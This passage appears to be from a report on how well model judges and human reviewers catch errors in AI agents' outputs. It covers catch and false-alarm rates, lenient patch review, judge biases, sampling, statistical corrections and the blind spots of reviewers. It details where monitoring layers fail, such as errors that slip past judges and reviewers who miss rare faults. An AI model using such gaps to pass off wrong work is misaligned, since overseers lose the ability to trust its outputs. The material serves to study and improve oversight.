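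To find out what happens to accuracy, the researchers paired each wrong plan with a correct plan that differed only in the last action. They then had judges review the last one, two, three, five or eight actions of each plan. In the longer stretches, the earlier actions had not yet run, so the judge did not have their results. The score is the catch rate minus the share of correct plans rejected:

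$$J = \text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that rejects everything scores 0. The table shows the shop agent's results in per cent, with $J$ in percentage points.

| Actions per review | Claude Opus 4.8: catch | False alarms | $J$ | Llama 3.3 70B: catch | False alarms | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5 | 3.2 | 95.3 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 34.6 |
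| 2 | 100 | 19.4 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 19.4 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 32.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 54.8 | 34.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 74.2 | 25.8 | 91.5 | 80.6 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 3.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama both became nearly useless as judges when they read eight actions at a time, because they rejected almost every correct plan. Catch rate alone doesn't show this, since Opus caught as many errors with eight actions as with two, and Llama's catch rate rose steadily. Reading single actions was not always best either. Llama sometimes reported discrepancies that did not exist, and it rejected one exchange in which the requested and proposed items matched word for word. With one more action for context, its false alarms fell by more than half.

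The missing results explain much of the decline. When Han and colleagues supplied the results of the earlier actions, Llama's false-alarm rate at eight actions fell from 93.5 to 29.0 per cent. They had already instructed the judge not to treat a missing result as evidence of error, but it often rejected plans for that reason anyway. In practice, real results are not available until the actions run, and results predicted by a model hardly helped at eight actions.

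Han and colleagues also asked the judges for an error probability from 0 to 100. When each review of the shop agent covered two actions, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong plan a higher number than the correct one in about 99 per cent of comparisons. With eight actions per review, it did so in only 79 per cent, so a different threshold would not have fixed the problem with long reviews. In a second setting, where agents write programs that use several apps, the figure stayed at 87 per cent, and a stricter standard for rejection would have removed much of the harm.

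The false-alarm rates for the shop come from only 31 correct plans, all taken from reference solutions. Llama rejected the agent's own correct drafts less often, 9.2 per cent of them when the stretch was one action long, although that rate also rose with longer stretches. The catch rates for long stretches are probably too high, because the wrong action always came last. When the researchers made it the fourth of eight actions, the catch rate of a smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, fell from 100 to 24 per cent.

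False alarms matter most where errors are rare. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports on a final check that rejected 83 of 137 wrong results from a shop agent (61 per cent) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17 per cent). Most of its rejections were justified, because more than half of the results were wrong. If only one result in ten were wrong and the two rejection rates stayed the same, about 28 per cent of rejections would be justified, and staff who checked them would soon come to expect false alarms.

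### Reviewing patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A judge can also be too lenient. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Shen and colleagues classed 35 as correct and 55 as wrong, nearly all of the 55 because they failed SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests.

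Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. It received the problem report and the project's code with the patch applied. It could run the program and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and did not receive the official fix or the tests used to set the labels. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

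| Model and effort | Wrong patches caught (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 18 (33%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 (53%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 30 (55%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 19 (35%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 22 (40%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
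| Haiku 5.5, low | 12 (22%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 20 (36%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Every model caught more wrong patches at higher effort, but none caught more than 55 per cent at any setting. Opus made almost all of its gain between low and medium effort, while Sonnet gained more between medium and high. Haiku at high effort caught nearly as many as Opus at medium for about 8 per cent of the cost, although 90 patches are too few to show that the two are equally good. Shen and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance only for Opus. Haiku and Sonnet returned 15 verdicts that the program could not read. These appear as rejections in the table, but a team using such a reviewer would need a rule for handling unreadable verdicts.

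The low false-alarm rates alone don't show that the judge is accurate, because a judge that accepts every patch never raises a false alarm. At low effort, Opus accepted 33 correct patches, 12 of them without any recorded reasoning. It also accepted six wrong patches without recorded reasoning. The practical benefit is modest. If one patch in six is wrong, keeping only the patches that Opus accepts at medium effort raises the share that are correct from 83 per cent to about 91 per cent.

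Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments named the defect that made the patch wrong. The models may have been too lenient, or they may have been right that the defect did not matter. The second explanation is plausible because strict tests can check for behaviour that the problem report never mentions, as OpenAI found in its audits of coding benchmarks. Shen and colleagues had a model compare each failed test with the report, and it judged that the report did not require the tested behaviour for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. It found a clear requirement for only six, and Opus caught five of those at medium and high effort.

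The catch rate for defects that clearly matter could be well above 55 per cent, but six patches are too few to establish the rate. Opus 5.5, one of the reviewers under test, made this comparison, and no person checked its work. Shen and colleagues also changed 11 labels after the reviews were finished, though this did not alter their conclusions about the hypotheses.

Familiarity with the code did not seem to help Opus judge patches. For 38 of 67 problems, it could reproduce from the problem report alone every line of the official fix that was not in the report, presumably because it had seen those lines in training. At medium effort, it accepted 64 per cent of the wrong patches for these problems, and 27 per cent for problems whose fix it could reproduce only in part. It may have compared patches with the memorised fix instead of checking them against the report. The problems with memorised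 fixes may also have been harder to review.

### Order, length and tone

Researchers test a judge for bias by changing something that should not affect the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues gave judges two answers to the same question, one known to be better, and changed the answers' order or style. They measured the share of verdicts that changed and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same request twice, so that ordinary inconsistency would not count as bias.

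The order in which two answers appeared used to have a large effect on model judges' verdicts. When the answers swapped places, two judges from 2024 changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while five language models from 2026 each changed at most six. Other tests show that some models still have order bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5 did not stick to the same answer after a swap, and found that the model had favoured whichever answer came second in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral.

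The direction of the bias can change even within one model, so a result from one task may not carry over to another. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second answer in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough, because all eight typed decision models had that instruction and still showed the bias. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the bias but takes twice as many calls. The bias does not arise when a judge checks a single contract record, because there is no second answer to compare.

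Model judges' preference for long answers has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the two older judges, rewarded padding. All five newer language models penalised it, even when the padded answer was the better one. Automatically marking down long answers to offset the old bias could therefore make a newer judge worse. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that some judges of combined images and text still strongly favour long answers.

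Polish and tone still influence verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues cite a test of Jev, a typed decision model, in which writing the worse answer more elaborately lowered the model's accuracy by 8.8 points, although Jev was not biased towards longer answers as such. In their own tests, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent. Tone also affected the newer language models' verdicts. Some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable, since the rewriting could also have made the answers less clear.

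A bias can raise or lower a judge's accuracy, depending on which answer has the feature that triggers it. Typed decision models were less likely to choose an answer with an invented citation. Their median accuracy rose from 66 to 81 per cent when the citation was in the worse answer and fell to 41 per cent when it was in the better one. A test that put citations only in worse answers would have made this bias look like better judgement. Such features can also change a score without changing the verdict. For four of the features tested, including order and tone, the typical typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the requests while its choice stayed the same. These shifts do not affect an accept-or-reject decision, but they change the reward when developers use the score in training.

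## What a sample reviewed by humans can reveal

Calculating a judge's catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. For a system in daily use, that knowledge usually comes from people who review a sample of its outputs. These reviewers can correct only the errors in that sample, so their work is more useful for discovering kinds of error that nobody had listed and for measuring how often the automatic layers are right.

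Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs a month and reviewers read 3,000 of them, chosen at random. Even if they catch every error in that sample, they will remove only about 3 per cent of all the errors. But if 100 of the outputs share a fault that nobody had thought of, the reviewers will see about three of them. One may be enough for the developers to write a new rule or add a line to the judge's instructions, and that change then applies to every output.

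A random sample works well for measuring the error rate because the estimate's precision depends on how many outputs people review, and hardly at all on the size of the batch. If 8 per cent of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 500 gives an estimate within about 2.4 percentage points of the true rate 95 times in 100, whether the batch has 20,000 outputs or 2 million.

### How many outputs reviewers must read

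Let $p$ be the share of outputs that contain a certain error, and $s$ the share of those errors that a reviewer notices. One randomly chosen output reveals the error with probability $ps$ and fails to reveal it with probability $1 - ps$. All $n$ outputs in a sample fail to reveal it with probability $(1 - ps)^n$, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1 - ps)^n$$

Solving for $n$ gives the sample needed for a chosen chance of detection:

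$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - P)}{\ln(1 - ps)}$$

The table gives the number of outputs a reviewer must read for a 95 per cent chance of catching an error at least once. If the error occurs in one output per 1,000, a perfect reviewer must read $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999$, or about 3,000 outputs. A reviewer who notices 80 per cent of such errors must read about 3,740.

| Error rate | Reviewer notices all | Notices 80% | Notices 50% |
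|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 37,446 | 59,914 |

Finding an error that is ten times rarer takes a sample about ten times larger, so plain random review soon becomes too expensive for rare errors. If reviewers cannot recognise the error, $s$ is zero and no sample is large enough. This could happen when they check outputs against the same mistaken instructions that the system followed.

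The formula assumes that the sample is drawn at random. Errors often come in clusters, for example when a software update breaks every output for one afternoon, and a reviewer who reads 3,000 consecutive outputs from another day will see none of them. A reviewer who does see one may correct it as an isolated slip without reporting it, leaving the wider problem undiscovered.

### When reviewers find no errors

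A sample without errors still leaves room for some in the rest of the batch. To find how many, set the chance of a clean sample, $(1 - p)^n$, to 5 per cent and solve for $p$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1 - p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the answer is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of n outputs, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for samples of more than about 30. For example, if reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 random outputs, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. A batch of 100,000 could still contain up to 1,000 errors at that rate.

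The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error in the outputs they review. If they notice only a share $s$ of the errors, the limit becomes $3/(ns)$. With $s = 0.8$, the same 300 outputs in which they found no errors give a limit of 1.25 per cent.

### Reviewing some outputs more often than others

In stratified sampling, the organisers divide the outputs into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. This guarantees that a small but important group receives enough review. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 outputs are routine and the other 10,000 lead to irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer's data. Reviewers read 250 from each group and find 5 errors among the routine outputs (2 per cent) and 30 among the others (12 per cent).

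Together they found 35 errors in 500 outputs, or 7 per cent, but that isn't the error rate of the batch, because half the sample came from a group that makes up only a tenth of it. The correct estimate weights each group's rate by its size. If group $h$ has $N_h$ of the $N$ outputs and an error rate of $\bar{y}_h$ in the sample, then

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar{y}_h = 0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 3\%$$

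Weighting each reviewed output by the number of outputs it represents gives the same result. Each reviewed routine output represents 360 outputs and each reviewed irreversible one represents 40, so the estimated total is $5 \times 360 + 30 \times 40 = 3{,}000$ errors.

Risk-weighted sampling extends this to individual outputs. An output's chance of review rises with the likely damage from an error, or with a risk score, and each reviewed output is given a weight of one divided by that chance. An output with a 5 per cent chance counts as 20, and one with a 0.5 per cent chance counts as 200. Reviewers see more of the errors that matter, but the estimate for the whole batch becomes less stable, since a single error in a rarely sampled group carries a large weight. Every output also needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot recover information about a group that nobody reviews.

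Leaving out the weights causes an error that a larger sample does not remove. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows this with PRISM, a dataset of conversations whose users graded every response. The researchers drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then treated the samples as random. The bias remained as the samples grew, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95 per cent of the time. For example, if users reject 10 per cent of responses and the rejected ones are twice as likely to be sampled, they make up about 18 per cent of a sample of any size.

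An unweighted sample can still be useful if those reporting it make clear what it represents. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a test of model judges on 135 outputs for each type of score, 15 from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's possible scores. The even spread gave experts enough borderline cases to examine. The paper states that the agreement figures describe that sample, not the judges' average agreement over the raw outputs.

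### Why reviewers must also read accepted outputs

Many organisations have people review only the outputs that an automatic layer has flagged. Suppose a judge checks 10,000 outputs, catches 70 per cent of the faulty ones and also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. Reviewers would never see the other 30 per cent of the faulty outputs.

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
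| Judge flags | 754 | 446 | 1,200 |
| Judge accepts | 323 | 8,477 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,077 | 8,923 | 10,000 |

Reviewers who read all 1,200 flagged outputs learn that 446 flags, or 37 per cent, are false alarms, but they learn nothing about the 323 errors the judge missed. The figures in the top row would be the same if the judge had missed 3 errors or 3,000. A catch rate calculated from the reviewed outputs alone would be 100 per cent, because the judge flagged every error in that set.

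Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to determine whether cancer is present only to men whose result is above a threshold, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only positive results makes a test's catch rate look too high and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, look too low. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro had a similar gap because it covered only flagged tasks.

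The remedy is to have people review a random sample of the accepted outputs. If they read 400 of the 8,800, they can expect to find about 15 errors. Each reviewed output represents 22 accepted ones, so the estimate is 330 misses and a catch rate of $754 / (754 + 330)$, or about 70 per cent. This estimate is quite uncertain, because 15 errors in 400 are compatible with one miss in every 16 to 44 accepted outputs, and so with a catch rate from about 58 to 79 per cent. Good judges are harder to measure this way because they leave few misses to find, and the medical simulation study found that statistical corrections for verification bias work poorly when misses are few.

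### Correcting the judge's error count

The judge in this example flags 12 per cent of outputs, but that isn't the true error rate, because some flags are false alarms and the judge misses some errors. If reviewers have measured how often each happens, they can estimate the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

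Let $f$ be the share of outputs that the judge flags, $c$ its catch rate, and $b$ its specificity, here the share of correct outputs that it accepts. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the flagged share is the sum of true detections and false alarms:

$$f = c\,p + (1 - b)(1 - p)$$

Solving for the true error rate $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{f + b - 1}{c + b - 1} = \frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.70 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.65} \approx 10.8\%$$

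The denominator is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, the same $J$ that Han and colleagues used to score judges of shop agents. If $J$ is zero, the judge flags wrong and correct outputs equally often, so its flags contain no information about the error rate. If $J$ is small, the formula greatly magnifies any mistake in the other numbers.

Even with a $J$ of 0.65, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the specificity. Suppose reviewers estimated the specificity from 200 correct outputs, of which the judge flagged 10. That sample is compatible with specificities from about 0.91 to 0.97, for which the formula gives true error rates from 5 to 13 per cent. When errors are rare, most outputs are correct, so a small increase in the false-alarm rate produces many extra flags.

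Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to model judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. They simulated a judge that recognises 90 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of incorrect ones. Its raw score overstated a system's accuracy when the true figure was below 75 per cent and understated it above that. For all but a few values of the true accuracy, the usual 95 per cent interval around the raw score almost never contained that value. The corrected interval, based on 200 human labels, contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

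The human labels used to correct a judge could also give an estimate on their own, so correcting the judge doesn't show that it was worth using. Lee and colleagues examined seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. After correction, none gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

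The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the outputs reviewers used to measure those rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when those rates differ. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen's answers ($J = 0.38$) than Gemma's ($J = 0.09$).

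The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval from 19 to 49. The correction made a wrong answer worse, and the interval gave false confidence in it. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each system and the difference between them, but a difference near zero doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in $J$ were compatible with zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

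### Correcting a score with a fresh random sample

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, measures the judge's average error on a random sample and subtracts it from the judge's score for the whole batch. This method doesn't require estimating the catch rate or specificity.

Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of all outputs. People review a random sample and pass 82 per cent of it, while the judge passes 89 per cent of the same sample. The judge is 7 points too generous, so the estimate for the batch is

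$$\hat{\theta} = 90\% - (89\% - 82\%) = 83\%$$

The calculation can also start from the reviewers' pass rate of 82 per cent. The judge passed 89 per cent of the sample and 90 per cent of the whole batch, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the batch, so the estimate rises by one point to 83 per cent. This adjustment corrects for chance differences between the sample and the batch, so the judge mainly makes the estimate more precise. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight $\lambda$, estimated from the data. If the judge's scores are useless, $\lambda$ is near 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

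This makes it safer with weak judges than the Rogan–Gladen formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on human choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They drew 10 per cent of the human labels in each set, or 41 to 49 labels, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. They then estimated how often people preferred Claude. The 90 per cent confidence intervals from Rogan–Gladen averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide, out of a possible 100. Those from basic prediction-powered inference averaged 35 to 44 points, and those from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30.

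Yet 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval roughly 25 points wide by the standard formula, so the judges seem to have added no precision here. The judges were weak, with $J$ from 0.14 to 0.46.

How much a judge can add depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise without the judge:

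$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

Here $N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of outputs with human labels and $N$ is the number with judge scores. The judge in the table of 10,000 outputs has a $\rho^2$ of about 0.38, so 200 human labels combined with its scores would give an estimate about as precise as 320 human labels alone. Arawjo concludes from simulations that a judge becomes worthwhile at a $\rho^2$ of about 0.4 and is too poor to use below 0.2.

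The benefit of adding judge scores is also limited. Kim (2026) calculates in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that at a $\rho^2$ of 0.70, 65 human reviews and 2,000 judge scores match the precision of 200 human reviews. Even with unlimited judge scores, matching that precision would take at least 60 human reviews.

Organisers could save further reviews by sending people more of the outputs on which the judge is unreliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge predicts human ratings well for 500 outputs ($\rho^2 = 0.8$) and badly for another 500 ($\rho^2 = 0.3$). Matching 200 human reviews then takes at least 94, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101 by the same formula, so the saving is small. It never exceeded 12.9 per cent in Kim's comparisons. A stronger reason to sample unevenly is that reviewers see more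 of the serious errors.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, suggest that most teams can use a simpler method, which sorts outputs into ten groups by judge score, reviews the same proportion of each group, and weights the human results by group size. They compared methods on datasets in which people had already labelled every output, hiding the labels and revealing only those for the outputs each method selected. With a quarter of the outputs labelled, adding the best fixed prediction-powered correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1 to 5 per cent, because sorting by score had already used most of the judge's information.

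Liu and colleagues also found that uneven sampling could increase the error. A method that relies on the judge's confidence collects few human labels in groups where the judge is confident. If human verdicts in those groups vary widely, so few labels give a poor estimate.

### What the corrections assume

Both corrections need human labels from a representative sample of the outputs in question, but they fail in different ways when conditions change. Suppose that when reviewers measured the judge in the table, 10.8 per cent of outputs were wrong and it flagged 12 per cent, overstating the error rate by 1.2 points. If the true rate later rises to 20 per cent and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will flag 18 per cent. Subtracting the old 1.2 points gives 16.8 per cent, which is too low, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 20 per cent.

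Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. Its advantage disappears if the judge's error rates also change, as they did between Gemma and Qwen. A team that can have people review a fresh random sample from each batch does better with PPI++ or Liu and colleagues' weighted human average.

The standard calculations also assume that earlier results did not influence which outputs people reviewed next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods for combining judge scores with human feedback depend on this assumption, and proposes a method for ranking models without it. The problem arises when reviewers find errors in one area of a first batch, concentrate on that area and then pool all the labels. When Liu and colleagues used early results to guide later sampling on a set of question-answering systems, ordinary 95 per cent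 intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 per cent of the time.

Developers must also keep the human labels they use to correct a judge's results separate from those they use to improve the judge. If they rewrite the judge's instructions to remove its disagreements with the human labels, the judge will agree with humans more often on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo advises tuning the judge on separate data and collecting at least 30 human labels for each system being compared.

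Perfect agreement on 30 labels would be weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because by the rule of three it could still disagree with human reviewers on up to 10 per cent of outputs. Prediction-powered inference would nevertheless treat the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the labelled set, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality, graded by judges with various biases, and counted how often a standard test on the raw scores found a difference. For ratings on a scale, these false differences were most common when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on the usual measures, a range that researchers often describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge makes little random error that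 could hide a small systematic preference, so the test detects the preference as a difference in quality.

Finally, both methods treat the human labels as correct, because catch rate and specificity are defined for outputs whose true state is known with certainty. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* makes this point about medical tests. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a way to settle disagreements. If reviewers overlook an error that the judge flagged, the flag counts as a false alarm and lowers the judge's estimated specificity.

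In the prediction-powered example, an estimated pass rate of 83 per cent means that reviewers would reject 17 per cent of outputs if they read them all. If they notice only 80 per cent of incorrect outputs and never reject a correct one, the true error rate is about 21 per cent. Reviewing more outputs would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct for the errors that reviewers miss.

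## What human reviewers catch and miss

How many errors reviewers miss depends on the kind of error and on how their work is organised. The best record of what they find comes from software, where programmers have formally inspected one another's code since the 1970s.

### What reviewers find in code

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) sorted 759 defects from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. A defect was anything that a review team agreed fell short of good quality. The categories included functional defects, which could make the program fail when it runs, and evolvability defects, which make the code harder to understand or change, such as a misleading name or a function in the wrong module.

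About three quarters of the findings were evolvability defects. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77 per cent at the company and 85 per cent among the students. More than half of the company's evolvability defects concerned the structure of the code, about a third concerned names, comments and other documentation, and about a tenth concerned layout. A test can't detect these defects, because the program behaves the same with or without them. They can still slow down later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same things, in which adding a feature took 28 per cent longer in the badly structured one and fixing errors took 36 per cent longer.

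Later work on open-source software found nearly the same proportions. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) looked at more than 30 projects that claimed to review all their code and found only two that did. They classified over 1,400 changes that programmers in those two projects made during review, and 69 to 81 per cent concerned maintainability. Counting changes instead of comments also let them see that programmers discarded 7 to 35 per cent of reviewers' comments. Of the changes, 10 to 22 per cent were not responses to any comment, and developers in one project explained that programmers had nearly always made these on their own initiative. Such changes appeared only where a reviewer had also requested something, so a comment may prompt programmers to reread their own work.

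These percentages are shares of what reviewers found, not catch rates. Reviewers who found every functional defect would still report mostly maintainability problems if the code contained few functional defects. That is plausible here, since the programmers in the 2009 study had tried out their code before the review. Neither study counted the defects that reviewers missed. Mäntylä and Lassenius quote an older estimate that reviews catch 60 per cent of a product's defects, but the figure is hard to apply elsewhere because researchers define "defect" so differently.

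The pattern may differ for code that AI agents write. METR's maintainers rejected many patches for functional faults that the tests had missed, so reviewers of AI code may have more such faults to find. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 19,450 comments on pull requests (code changes proposed for review) that coding agents submitted. Besides correctness, the reviewers often commented on documentation, structure, style, tests and security.

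Automatic formatters can correct nearly all layout problems without a human reviewer. One of the two open-source projects used a formatter, and its reviewers had few layout changes left to request. Deciding that a function belongs in another module, however, takes knowledge of the whole program and of its developers' plans for it.

### Why rare errors go unnoticed

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, with volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

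Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30 per cent of cancers in their normal clinical work, but 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common.

How often each kind of target appears also affects whether people spot it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A reviewer who finds errors every day could therefore miss a kind that appears once a year. This makes random review less effective at finding new kinds of error, because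 a reviewer who notices only 27 per cent of cases needs a sample nearly four times as large as a perfect reviewer would.

Psychologists separate two possible reasons for the extra misses. People may become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or they may demand more evidence before they report one. Let $H$ be the catch rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity $d'$ and the decision criterion $c$ are then

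$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

A reviewer with a $d'$ of 2 and a neutral criterion ($c = 0$) catches 84 per cent of errors and rejects 16 per cent of correct outputs. If the same reviewer becomes more reluctant to object and $c$ rises to 1, the catch rate falls to 50 per cent, which triples the misses, and the false-alarm rate falls to 2 per cent. The reviewer's ability to distinguish good outputs from bad ones hasn't changed.

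According to experiments reviewed in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), most of the effect comes from such a shift in the criterion. People also stop searching sooner. Both habits make sense if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible. Among 1,000 outputs with 10 errors, the neutral reviewer makes about 159 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms, while the reluctant one makes about 28. But the reluctant reviewer misses five errors instead of one or two, which is worse overall when a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

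Simple remedies for missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that researchers tried, including having two people search as a team and forcing slower answers. The only one that improved detection interrupted the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right. It also increased false alarms.

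### How an earlier layer affects the reviewer

A good automatic layer can lead reviewers to miss a larger share of the remaining errors, because it makes errors rarer. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer who reads them all misses 10 per cent of the errors. The organisation then adds a model judge that removes 900 of the wrong outputs and, for simplicity, none of the correct ones. The share of outputs with errors that the reviewer reads falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the reviewer still missed 10 per cent of errors, 10 would get past both layers, but if the miss rate rose to 30 per cent, 30 would get through.

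The judge is still worth having, since 100 errors got through without it. In general, let $m$ be the share of errors that the earlier layer misses, $h$ the reviewer's miss rate without that layer, and $h'$ the miss rate with it. Adding the layer reduces the errors that get through only if

$$m\,h' < h$$

If the reviewer's miss rate triples after a filter is added, the filter has to catch more than two thirds of the errors for fewer to get through than with review alone. An effective filter will usually do this. The greater danger is that the organisation measures its reviewers' catch rate on a batch full of errors and assumes the rate will stay the same after it installs the filter.

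The filter also changes which errors reach the reviewer. A schema check catches missing currencies and impossible dates but passes incorrect records that look right. Because these are harder to spot, the reviewer's catch rate could fall even if the rarity of errors had no effect.

It is unclear how far the findings on rare targets apply to reading contracts or code. The experiments used images, and Caruso and colleagues point out that the effect depends on the feedback people get about their accuracy. In tests with road hazards and blood cells, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback. In some tasks where people classified items one at a time without feedback, they instead widened the category as its members became rare. A reviewer working under those conditions might start to reject harmless wording as real errors become rare.

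Reviewers in most organisations probably hear more about their wrong rejections than their wrong acceptances. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a contract record will soon hear from the colleague who has to redo it, while a wrongly accepted record may cause no visible trouble for months. This would push reviewers towards accepting. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses had the opposite effect, leading them to report too many cancers.

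### More outputs for the same reviewers

Coding agents have made software changes easy to produce, but people still have to read them. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 programmers from 31 countries with code review experience. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8 per cent had seen an increase in the number awaiting review, and 57.7 per cent called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter described low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers as a major problem. Each review may also take longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

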